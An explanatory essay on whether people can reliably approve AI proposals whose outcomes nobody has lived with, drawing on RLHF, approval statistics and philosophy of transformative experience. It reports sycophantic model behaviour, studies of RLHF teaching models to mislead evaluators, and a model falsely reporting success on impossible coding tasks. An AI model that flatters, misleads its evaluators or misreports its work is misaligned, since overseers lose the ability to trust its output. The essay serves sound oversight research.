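# How reliable is human approval of AI proposals whose outcomes nobody has experienced?

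## What it means for a person to approve an AI's proposal

AI systems now draft designs, policies, plans and software, and a person usually decides whether to go ahead with them. A *proposal* is anything of this kind that an AI system puts forward for a person to accept or reject. Its *outcome* is what the world, and life in it, would be like if someone carried out the proposal. An *evaluator* is a person whose judgement decides whether a proposal goes ahead, or how strongly developers reward an AI system for making it. *Approval* is the evaluator's favourable judgement.

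People often approve things on thin evidence, but they can usually draw on somebody's experience. A town council considering a new roundabout can visit existing roundabouts and talk to the people who use them. For some proposals this is impossible, because no one has experienced a comparable outcome.

Suppose an AI system proposes an implant that lets two people feel each other's moods, so that when one is anxious, the other feels anxious too. Surgeons could count infections and check whether removing the device is as safe as implanting it. Accountants could estimate its price, and engineers could test the signal's accuracy by comparing the mood one wearer receives with the mood the other reports. These checks would not show how shared moods affect a marriage, or a workplace where a manager is linked to a subordinate this way. A couple might quarrel less because neither can hide resentment,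 but they might also start policing their own feelings for each other's sake. Evaluators could not ask anyone about these effects, because nobody has lived with such an implant.

This question is more urgent now because AI systems took on much longer tasks in 2026. At the self-driving company Nuro, for example, research agents work overnight and give engineers finished code to review in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Developers also increasingly use AI systems to check AI work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify this oversight.

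### Training signal, permission and standard

Developers use approval to train AI systems. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). Developers start with a language model already tuned on good example answers. They show people two of the model's answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores 2 higher. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point,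 because optimizing too hard for an imperfect score can lead the model to exploit the score's flaws.

That formula uses only the differences between scores, so the comparisons show which of two answers people prefer, but not whether either is good. The method also assumes that people can recognise a good answer even if they could not have written it. This is often true, but researchers have checked it less than one might expect. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers do not report how far their raters agreed with each other.

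*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Users in a small trial had liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only partly responsible. Still, the trial users had tried the model before they approved of it, which nobody could do with the implant.

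Approval also works as permission. An AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as email or a command line, pauses before a consequential step and asks a person to allow it. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of requests for single actions. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so little can be concluded from that figure alone. But when the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and slipped in one plainly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Real users may do somewhat better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing these prompts with an automated check. Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time. People evidently look harder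 at a whole course of action, and a proposal for a mood implant is far more like a plan than a command.

Some designs bring permission and training closer together. An approval-directed agent, for example, would choose each step by how highly a person would rate it.

The most ambitious use of approval is as the standard for a good outcome, which is then defined as one that people approve of or prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the ratings developers collect cannot serve as this standard. Raters typically answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows its instructions, and the paper calls their answers judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". Someone who gives the implant proposal top marks may mean only that it is good engineering writing, not that anybody should want the implant.

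Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further and would stop using approval to judge proposals. They would judge a business plan by whether the business survives and a clinical recommendation by how patients fare, on measures fixed in advance. They accept that somebody still has to choose the measure, and that advice about education looks different when scored by earnings than when scored by personal autonomy. This problem is manageable for a business, but choosing the measure is most of the question for the implant, because people who disagree about the implant will also disagree about whether fewer quarrels count as success.

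Kazeev and Phan are right that if approval is the standard, an approved proposal cannot be bad, and it makes no sense to ask how reliable approval is. Measuring reliability requires a separate standard. One candidate compares *approval before*, the evaluator's verdict before anyone has lived with the outcome, with *approval after*, the verdict once people have. This comparison is imperfect because living with an outcome can change the people who judge it, but it allows for an evaluator to be wrong.

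### Prediction errors, valuation errors and misled evaluators

An evaluator makes a *prediction error* when they are wrong about what a proposal would bring about, and a *valuation error* when they are wrong about how good or bad that would be. Suppose one evaluator approves the implant because she expects couples to quarrel less, but they quarrel more. She made a prediction error. Another correctly predicts that each spouse will always know when the other is bored. He expects this to feel like closeness, but it feels like surveillance, so he made a valuation error.

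Better forecasts and more testing can correct a prediction error, but they would not help the second evaluator, whose forecast was already accurate. Asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs proved false is one way to find out which part of a verdict rests on prediction. Kazeev and Phan consider this an improvement on collecting ratings alone, but only a partial one, because people's existing beliefs also influence their answers to the hypothetical. With the implant, someone can say with real confidence, "if it made us quarrel more, I would be against it", but to judge "if it felt like surveillance", they would have to imagine something they have never felt.

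A change of mind does not always mean the earlier view was mistaken, either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences that change because a person has learned something from those that change because the person's values have. They argue that in the second case, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. A man who stops caring about emotional privacy after five years with the implant may have discovered that privacy never mattered much to him, or his values may have changed.

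Evaluators can also make mistakes because the AI system presented its proposal in a misleading way. These are still mistakes about facts or value, but the misleading presentation pushes evaluators towards approval. This can happen even if no one designed the system to deceive, because training will favour pleasing answers if raters reward them.

There is decent evidence that raters favor answers that agree with them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers, which affirm the user regardless, about 9% higher in quality than other answers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four different sets of instructions. When a user kept pushing back in a benchmark test, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special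 instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet in two studies with about 200 people each, participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The participants were discussing policy topics or improving emails and did not work on the benchmark questions, so the studies do not show anyone approving a wrong answer, but they do suggest that honest advisers get lower ratings.

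It is less clear how much this damages people's decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to a measurably sycophantic model still made people more accurate on average, at least on questions with a correct answer, apparently because the information helped them more than the flattery misled them. We shouldn't assume the same for the implant's effect on marriages, where neither the model nor the user has a correct answer to converge on.

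A stronger claim is that RLHF makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes per item to judge a model's work from before and after RLHF. In one version of a reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. On programming tasks, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The model barely improved at either task.

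These numbers now look unreliable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the training code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases, and that the reward model never saw the stories. When the three researchers fixed these faults in one of the reading set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the apparent cheating disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

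The faulty set-up is still relevant, because a reward model that scores arguments about a story it has never seen is in roughly the same position as a person who scores arguments about a life nobody has led. But the comparison offers only limited support, because the cheating did not return when the critics trained the newer model with both faults restored. They hid the stories from the reward model and cut them short for the model being trained, and accuracy stayed near chance.

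In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what a right answer is, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. On some fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically wrong, and they argue that training on approval there removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Current systems still make many noticeable errors. In tests the paper cites, GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and falsely reported success in 29% of samples, which a programmer can catch by running the code. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks where nobody can catch the errors unaided.

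### Measuring reliability with two rates

An evaluator's reliability depends on both the share of good proposals they approve and the share of bad proposals they approve. Neither rate is enough alone, because an evaluator could approve every good proposal by approving everything, or avoid approving any bad ones by rejecting everything.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied people supervising an AI agent. With an ordinary permission prompt, participants approved 91.7% of legitimate requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones. Anthropic's figure of 97% for everyday use combines safe and unsafe requests, so it is not equivalent to either rate.

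Suppose that 30 of every 100 proposals are good. An evaluator who approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones will approve 24 good proposals and 14 bad ones, so 63% of her approvals are good. An evaluator who approves 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones will approve 18 good proposals and 28 bad ones, so only 39% of her approvals are good. That is still better than the 30% she would get by approving everything, but most of the proposals she approves are bad, and she approves more proposals in total than the first evaluator does (46 compared with 38).

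The arithmetic follows a simple rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds that an approved proposal is good = odds that any proposal is good × (share of good approved ÷ share of bad approved)

In the example, the starting odds are 30 to 70. Rates of 80% and 20% multiply them by 4, while rates of 60% and 40% multiply them by 1.5. The starting odds matter as much as the evaluator. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests shown to people were legitimate, and with the ordinary prompt 110 of 176 approvals (62.5%) went to legitimate requests. If only 30 in 100 requests had been legitimate, the same rates would have lowered that share to about 42%.

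To measure these rates, researchers need to know which proposals were good. Hossain and colleagues knew because they had built the violations into their scenarios, and Anthropic knew because it had chosen the dangerous command. Surgeons could similarly test reviewers' judgment of the implant's safety by checking whether they spot a design that causes infections. But nobody could check reviewers' judgment of the implant's effect on a marriage until some couples had lived with it.

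## When an outcome is new to everyone who could judge it

Most AI proposals are less strange than the mood implant. An *unprecedented outcome* is an outcome of a kind that neither the evaluators nor anyone they could ask has experienced. The word "kind" matters because every outcome is new in some respect. The council's roundabout would be new, but it would differ from existing roundabouts in ways that hardly affect whether the town should want it.

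So we should sort outcomes by the features that affect how good they are. An outcome is unprecedented if it has such a feature, or a combination of them, that nobody available has lived with. For the implant, the feature is feeling another person's mood directly. People know what it is like to guess a partner's mood, or to catch it by being in the same room. These experiences may resemble the implant's effects, but nobody knows how closely, so two sensible evaluators could disagree about whether the implant is unprecedented or merely unusual.

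An outcome can also be new to one person and familiar to others. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, the philosophers Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) imagine a funfair attraction, the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience that almost none of them has had before. Thousands have gone in, and all report that they greatly valued it. A newcomer does not know what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too. The first customer had no such evidence, and neither does anyone judging the implant.

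Sometimes a whole panel of evaluators lacks experience that other people have. If hearing people are judging a new cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people a sense of sound, they can talk to people who already have cochlear implants or, better, invite them to join the panel. This only works if the evaluators have the time and permission to ask. A paid rater with a few minutes per answer usually has neither, so an outcome can be new to the rater and everyone the rater can consult, even though other people know it well.

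Outcomes stop being new gradually, as people live with them. After a few hundred couples had worn the mood implant for a year, later couples could ask them about it. But nobody could yet tell them what it was like to wear it for thirty years, or to live in a town where most people have one and refusing looks suspicious.

Whether a proposal works by a new method matters much less than whether its outcome is new. An AI system might time a city's traffic lights by a method that no engineer can follow. Engineers would have reason to worry, since a system they do not understand may fail in ways they did not predict. But drivers know what shorter waits are like, and the city can measure them. Engineers might understand every component of the mood implant and still have no idea what life with it is like.

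A new outcome may involve only familiar values. If the implant's only effect were to make people less lonely, evaluators would know that this was good. But new outcomes can also lead people to care about things they previously had little reason to name. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy, partly in response to portable cameras and intrusive newspapers. People surely disliked being spied on before then, so privacy may be an old value with a new name. Implant wearers might likewise come to care about having moods that are theirs alone, or about something that today's evaluators have no word for. Those evaluators would then lack the right standard for judging the implant, as well as experience of its effects.

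### Proposals that a test can settle

Some of the most impressive things AI systems produced in 2026 are new but fairly easy to judge. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about two quantities that can be computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are sums of a huge number of terms. There is a shortcut for the determinant, so that the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a polynomial in the grid's size *n*. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as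 exp(Ω(log<sup>4/3</sup> *n*)), which is faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. (The Ω means "at least some constant times this, once *n* is large".)

These arguments can be correct whether or not anyone finds them appealing. Both come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones, and Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally demand. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that is far less work than following the proof. Checking the proofs doesn't show how useful the new methods will be, but researchers can find that out by trying them on other problems.

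Laboratory tests can settle part of a new protein's value in the same way, and once the results are in, nobody needs an opinion about which designs look promising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes small proteins designed to stick to chosen targets in the body. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped pick candidates. 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, reports that a partner laboratory made 322 of the proteins and detected binding in 35, or 10.9%. Of those 35, 18 bound to the target IL-17A and only one to the target TrkA.

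But the tests did not show whether the proteins are stable, safe or effective as medicines. To learn that, researchers would eventually need patients to take them. As with the implant, somebody would have to go first, but a protein that worked would be a new way to reach a familiar outcome. Doctors already treat psoriasis with drugs that block IL-17A, and many patients can describe what it is like when their skin clears.

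Experts can misjudge a new thing even when a test exists. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but AlphaGo won. Deferring to a machine whose choices look wrong can also be a mistake. Two games later, AlphaGo lost after playing moves that looked like blunders and were. The commentators' surprise was a poor guide on its own, and Go players could tell the brilliant move from the blunders because the game has a score. One win does not prove that a particular move was good, but strong players and programs can replay the position as often as they like.

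There is no objective score for a new kind of constitution. Suppose an AI system proposes one under which every law lapses after ten years unless a randomly chosen jury of citizens renews it. Lawyers could look for contradictions, and programmers could simulate how quickly juries would get through the laws due for renewal. Historians could study ancient Athens, which filled many offices by lot, and modern laws with expiry dates. None of them could establish whether people living under this combination would feel responsible for their laws or just insecure about them. A couple could try the implant by themselves, but trying the constitution would take a whole country, and probably decades.

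These cases suggest that approval is hardest to trust when people can only find out whether an outcome is good by living with it. To judge it sooner, they must agree on what would count as good and be able to detect it in advance. Mathematicians agree that a proof should be valid, and Go players agree that the aim is to win, but people don't agree in this way on what makes a marriage or a government good.

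Evaluators can meet the criterion more easily when they reject a proposal than when they approve one. If the mood implant caused frequent seizures, an ordinary safety trial could show that people should not have it, almost regardless of what sharing moods is like. If it passed every safety trial, evaluators would still not know whether it was good. They may therefore be quite reliable at rejecting some unprecedented proposals and much less reliable at judging the ones that remain.

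Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. They cite a test in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat the test with better models, so the result may change.

The evaluation group METR found something similar when it updated its measurements of what models can do (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff saw little use in the evaluations that models designed for them. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by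 trial and error much more easily when a computer can check the answers.

Some open-ended work has precedents, however. The reviewers who rejected the AI-written papers knew what a good paper looks like, and METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they could tell that the models had fallen short. If models are equally weak at proposing new ways to live, evaluators may have a harder time noticing.

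### Choosing a reference class

An evaluator who has no way to test a proposal can still estimate how it will go from how similar proposals turned out. Those past cases are her *reference class*. The *reference class problem* is that any proposal belongs to many such classes, which can lead to different estimates.

Suppose 80% of past proposals for implanted medical devices turned out well, compared with only 30% of those for technology that lets partners monitor each other. (Both figures are invented.) The mood implant belongs to both classes. The evaluator starts out optimistic if she thinks of it as a medical device and doubtful if she thinks of it as a monitoring tool. She could know every statistic about both classes and still not know which figure to use.

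The choice of class also affects how strong her approval is as evidence. The earlier evaluator approves 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, so her approval raises a starting probability of 80% to about 94%, but a starting probability of 30% to only about 63%. Her 80% and 20% rates must also come from some set of past proposals. If those proposals were for pacemakers, the rates may greatly overstate her accuracy on a device that changes a marriage. The class changes again if an AI system drafts a thousand proposals and submits only the most appealing.

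The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible for car insurance, where a company has records for thousands of drivers of the same age in the same city. For the implant, the most relevant class is devices that let people feel each other's moods, and it has no members. To find any cases, the evaluator has to widen the class and decide which differences to ignore, which is the same decision she faced when asking whether the outcome was unprecedented.

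She might reply that her probability only measures how confident she feels, so she does not need a reference class. Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as one for people who define probability as a frequency, but Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that rival accounts face their own versions, including the account that defines probability as a degree of confidence. An evaluator who feels 55% confident can still ask why 55% is reasonable and 35% is not, and her answer will probably appeal to similar cases.

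*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that people who make many predictions at once can use statistical tools to keep the problem small, although the tools cannot solve it for an individual case. They could help a regulator who assesses thousands of similar devices and later learns how each one turned out, but would be much less useful to somebody deciding on the first mood implant.

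Even the cases an evaluator does have may be too few or too mixed to support a precise estimate. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Some philosophers, though not Elga, think the right response can be a range of probabilities. For the implant, the evaluator could say "between 63% and 94%". That is more candid than picking a number in the middle, but if she only approves proposals that are at least 75% likely to be good, she can't tell from the range whether to approve this one.

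### Gaps in what evaluators know

An overall estimate of success also hides what an evaluator is unsure about. Dougherty and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ignorance about experiences. *Which-ignorance* is not knowing which of several experiences one will have. *Qualia-ignorance* is not knowing what a particular experience is like. (Philosophers use "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience.)

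Which-ignorance and qualia-ignorance can each occur without the other. Someone who sees a grey sky may not know whether she will walk home wet or dry, but she knows what both are like, so she has only which-ignorance. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a bat that finds insects by echolocation illustrates qualia-ignorance alone. If there is a single experience of doing this, there is no doubt about which experience it is, but people do not know what it is like.

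Evaluators of the implant have both kinds of ignorance. They do not know whether a couple will feel closer or feel watched, which is which-ignorance. They also do not know what it is like to feel watched by someone who senses each moment of irritation, which is qualia-ignorance. Which-ignorance mostly leads to prediction errors, and qualia-ignorance mostly leads to valuation errors.

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, offers a standard way to handle which-ignorance. The evaluator gives each possible experience a probability and a value, multiplies the two, and adds up the results to get an *expected value*. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a couple will feel closer, worth +10, a 20% chance that they will feel watched, worth −20, and a 20% chance that they will notice no difference, worth 0:

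0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) + 0.2 × 0 = +2

She approves because the total is above zero. But if the chance of feeling watched is really 30% and the chance of feeling closer is only 50%, the total falls to −1 and she should have said no. It also falls to −1 if her probabilities were right but feeling watched is worse than she imagined, at −35 instead of −20. More evidence about how couples behave could correct the probabilities, but it is less clear what could correct the −20 before anyone has had the experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work started much of this debate, argues that for some experiences nobody can rationally assign such a number in advance.

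The calculation also assumes that the evaluator has listed every possibility that matters. *Unawareness* means that some never occurred to her. She may have considered closeness, surveillance and indifference without imagining that long-term wearers might lose track of whose mood is whose. This differs from thinking such confusion is unlikely, because she never assigned it a probability.

Decision theorists call the discovery of such possibilities *awareness growth*. In *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) defines it as expanding the set of outcomes that a person considers possible. Villiger also reports a view, associated with Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, that the puzzles about radically new experiences are one instance of the more general problem of how to act rationally when your list of possibilities may grow.

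A cautious evaluator could assign a 10% chance to "something I have not thought of". If she reduces her other probabilities in proportion, the possibilities she listed contribute +1.8. The total is negative if the unlisted possibility is worse than −18, which is slightly less bad than the −20 she gave to feeling watched. A fairly modest allowance for the unknown can therefore reverse her approval, and she has little basis for choosing either the 10% or the value of the unlisted possibility.

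Shrinking the old probabilities in proportion follows a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones keep the same ratios. The evaluator thought closeness was three times as likely as feeling watched, at 60% to 20%, and she still does, at 54% to 18%.

Steele and Stefánsson object that this rule does not hold in general, because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In the implant example, if wearers might mistake a partner's mood for their own, they may be less likely to feel watched, and also less likely to feel close, because they will not always notice that anyone else is there. An evaluator who learns of this possibility late would have to add it to her list and also reconsider the probabilities she had already settled.

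## Can a person know the value of an experience nobody has had?

The evaluator in the last example assigned a value of −20 to feeling watched by a partner, although she had never felt it. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that "the only competent judges" of which of two pleasures is better are people who have experienced both. For Mill, the better pleasure is the one that all or almost all of these people prefer, setting aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides. A fool may think that a fool's life is better than Socrates', but in Mill's view only Socrates has known both.

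Someone who has known only one of two pleasures can still apply Mill's test by asking people who have known both. Nobody can do that for the mood implant, because everyone has lived with moods that other people must guess at and no one has lived with the alternative. Our guesses about the implant may still be right, but we can't use Mill's test to find out which are until some people have lived both ways. An evaluator who has to decide sooner needs another kind of evidence, but L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences no other kind is enough.

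### Paul's argument

Paul's main example is the decision whether to have a child. She thinks that people facing such a decision usually imagine living each possible future and judge how good it would be. They are estimating its *subjective value*, the value it has for someone in virtue of what living it is like. Paul argues that this method fails when the future contains an *epistemically transformative experience*, one that teaches people what it is like, which they could not learn without having it. Dougherty and colleagues set out her argument in five steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

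1. Some life decisions, including whether to have a child, may lead to an experience that would be epistemically transformative for the person deciding.
2. If an experience would be epistemically transformative for her, she does not know beforehand what it would be like.
3. If she does not know what an experience is like, she cannot rationally judge the subjective value of an outcome that consists in having it.
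4. If she cannot rationally judge an outcome's subjective value, she cannot rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to that outcome.
5. So there are life decisions, including whether to have a child, that she cannot make rationally.

Premise 1 applies to many more decisions than whether to have a child. Dougherty and colleagues show this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. If she gets out and someone asks her on a date, there is a small chance that the date will eventually lead to her having a child. If she cannot give that outcome a value, she cannot calculate the expected value of saying yes. Almost every decision carries some chance of a new experience, so the argument would imply that people can make almost no decisions rationally.

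Paul has since narrowed her argument to high-stakes choices, and she never meant it to cover every small novelty. Randell (2023) explains in *Familiar transformative experiences* that although nobody knows exactly how the apple in their hand will taste, Paul counts only experiences of a new kind, and she sorts experiences into kinds roughly as people ordinarily do. Her argument still applies to the implant, which would be a high-stakes choice and, arguably, a new kind of experience.

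Premise 2 is true by definition if "know" means complete knowledge, but people can have partial knowledge of an experience they have not had. A childless person can imagine having a child. But on Paul's view, as Randell describes it, a person without an earlier experience of the same kind cannot tell whether what they imagine is accurate, and if it is, that is luck. An evaluator might imagine a couple with the implant on a quiet evening, each calmed by the other's calm, and be exactly right, but she could feel just as sure if she were wrong.

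Dougherty and colleagues find premise 4 highly plausible, but other philosophers reject it. Villiger describes several who think that an outcome's other values, such as its moral value, can be a sufficient basis for a decision. Sometimes the alternative is bad enough to settle the matter. Chan (2023), in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, reports the philosopher McKinnon's argument that a severely depressed trans person can rationally choose to transition without knowing exactly what it will be like. Paul replies that an unknown subjective value might always be good or bad enough to outweigh everything known. That is possible, but if that possibility alone ruled out a rational choice, a dying patient could not rationally accept an unfamiliar treatment. Premise 4 is more convincing for the implant, because most of the reasons for or against getting one concern what living with it would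 be like.

### Three ways to learn the value of an unfamiliar experience

Dougherty and colleagues mainly dispute premise 3. Paul supports it by saying that the value of having a child depends largely on what it is like. They reply that two people can have the same experience and value it differently. Mary might choose sugar over salt and her prison guard salt over sugar, even if sugar tastes exactly the same to both of them and so does salt. What an experience is like and how good it is for someone are therefore separate facts, and a person might have evidence about how good it would be without knowing what it is like. Most people have never spent a year in solitary confinement and do not know what it is like, but they can rationally judge that it would be bad.

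Dougherty and colleagues describe three ways these people could have learned this. The most obvious is *evaluative testimony*, in which people who have had an experience report how good or bad they found it. Newcomers to the Mystery Closet could rely on such reports. Mixed reports help too. If half the people who eat durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should think each reaction equally likely for her. Real testimony is usually messier. A guidebook might tell her that "many" people love durian and a "minority" find it disgusting, while a pen pal calls it the king of fruits and her guards shrug. She can learn from these responses, but she cannot turn them into a precise probability.

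Even plentiful testimony can mislead a person who differs from the people giving it. Chan describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss, who imagines that 50% of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who does not yet know whether she will have an epidural cannot claim to know that her own chance is 50%. Nobody is sure which traits predict such differences in how people experience parenthood, so a prospective parent may not know whose reports apply to her.

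People can also learn from behaviour whether an experience is pleasant. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a dog, Sparky, who races along a beach, dives into the sea for a tennis ball and chases a seagull with his tail wagging. Anyone watching can tell that he is having a good time, though no human knows what it is like to be a dog. Mary, who has never drunk alcohol, could likewise tell from a drunk person's laughter that the experience has been pleasant so far.

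The last method is to compare a new experience with familiar ones. Paul borrows an example from David Lewis, who wrote that he would never know what Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, tastes like unless he tried it. But if Mary reads that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, she can compare it with soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies. If all of those have revolted her, she has good reason to expect Vegemite will too. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children, and does not much mind the mess, has some reason to think he would enjoy being a parent.

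For an unprecedented outcome such as the implant, there is no testimony or observed human behaviour to draw on. Researchers might fit an early version to pairs of monkeys and see whether they groom each other more or keep apart. That would be some evidence, but monkeys probably don't worry, as people might, that a partner has noticed they are bored. People therefore have to judge the implant almost entirely by its similarity to experiences they already know.

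Similarity would be harder to use here than in the Vegemite example. Mary reads that Vegemite is salty, so somebody must already have tasted it. Dougherty and colleagues distinguish reports of what an experience resembles from reports of how good it is, but people can give either kind only after they have had the experience. With no such reports, evaluators of the implant have to work out what the experience would resemble from a description of what the device does.

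A person can sometimes know the value of an experience nobody has had. A chemist who measured the salt in a jar of Vegemite could predict that it would taste salty, because people have already tasted many salty things. Some patients with brain implants for Parkinson's disease have felt their mood change when doctors adjusted the settings. They could tell evaluators a little about having a mood with an outside cause, but none of them has felt someone else's mood.

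### How far similarity can take an evaluator

Several philosophers think people can learn a lot about an unfamiliar experience from similar ones. Chan summarises their arguments, most of which concern parenthood. Elizabeth Harman argues that raising a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives a person some evidence of what it is like. Nathaniel Sharadin breaks parenthood into parts, such as having too little sleep and money, which many childless people know well.

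Evaluators could treat the implant the same way. They know how it feels to be anxious for no obvious reason, to have a partner notice a mood they hoped to hide, and to become irritable because someone else is. But the combination may be much better or worse than its parts. Someone who can put up with each of these occasionally might find them unbearable all day, or might barely mind them after constant exposure.

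Amy Kind argues that imagination comes in degrees. A person who can imagine babysitting for an evening can gradually scale this up towards parenthood, and a skilled imaginer will get further than a poor one. Nomy Arpaly attributes many failures to our "crappy" imaginations, because we leave out details we could have worked out. Most people have never considered, for example, that hot coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach.

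Arpaly's view suggests that evaluators could imagine an ordinary day with the implant in detail. One partner's dread in a dentist's waiting room would reach the other on the motorway. A surgeon might have to operate while feeling her husband's fear at a horror film. Evaluators can predict both problems without feeling anything new. But Arpaly also warns that people overrate their imaginations and then dismiss evidence that would correct them, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative's description of depression. Because nobody has worn the implant, evaluators who overrate their picture of life with it have no wearer's description to correct them.

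Yuri Cath defends imagination by comparing it with memory. Even a parent who imagines having a second child has to reconstruct the first experience from memory, and the result will not match what happens. Cath argues that if an imperfect picture built from memory counts as knowing what an experience is like, an equally good picture built from imagination should count too. Randell reports that Cath makes an exception for a few radical cases, such as gaining a new sense. The implant falls near this exception because, although anxiety is familiar, nobody has ever sensed another person's anxiety directly.

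When Harman described experiences that resemble parenthood, Paul replied that if they were similar enough, parenthood was not transformative for Harman. This reply protects Paul's argument from the counterexample but makes the argument less useful. To apply it, evaluators would first have to establish how closely their own experiences resemble life with the implant, and if they could do that, they would already know most of what they wanted to find out.

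Psychologists have tried to describe how an estimate based on similarity could work. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, treat the value of an untried option as an inference from options the person has tried. Zimmerman and Ullman (2020), in *Models of Transformative Decision-Making*, apply the idea to unfamiliar and life-changing choices. Their hierarchical model groups particular things into kinds, and kinds into broader kinds. In the model, a person uses the closest group for which she has evidence, and the broader that group is, the less certain she is.

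A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose someone rates green grapes 6 out of 10 and red grapes 8, and somebody offers her a yellow grape. Suppose also that her ratings for varieties of the same fruit typically differ from that fruit's average by σ = 1 point, and that the averages for different fruits typically differ from her overall average of 5 by τ = 3 points. She should expect to rate the yellow grape at about 7, give or take 1.2. If it were a completely unfamiliar fruit, her best estimate would be her overall average, with a much larger margin:

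5, give or take √(τ² + σ²) = √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.2

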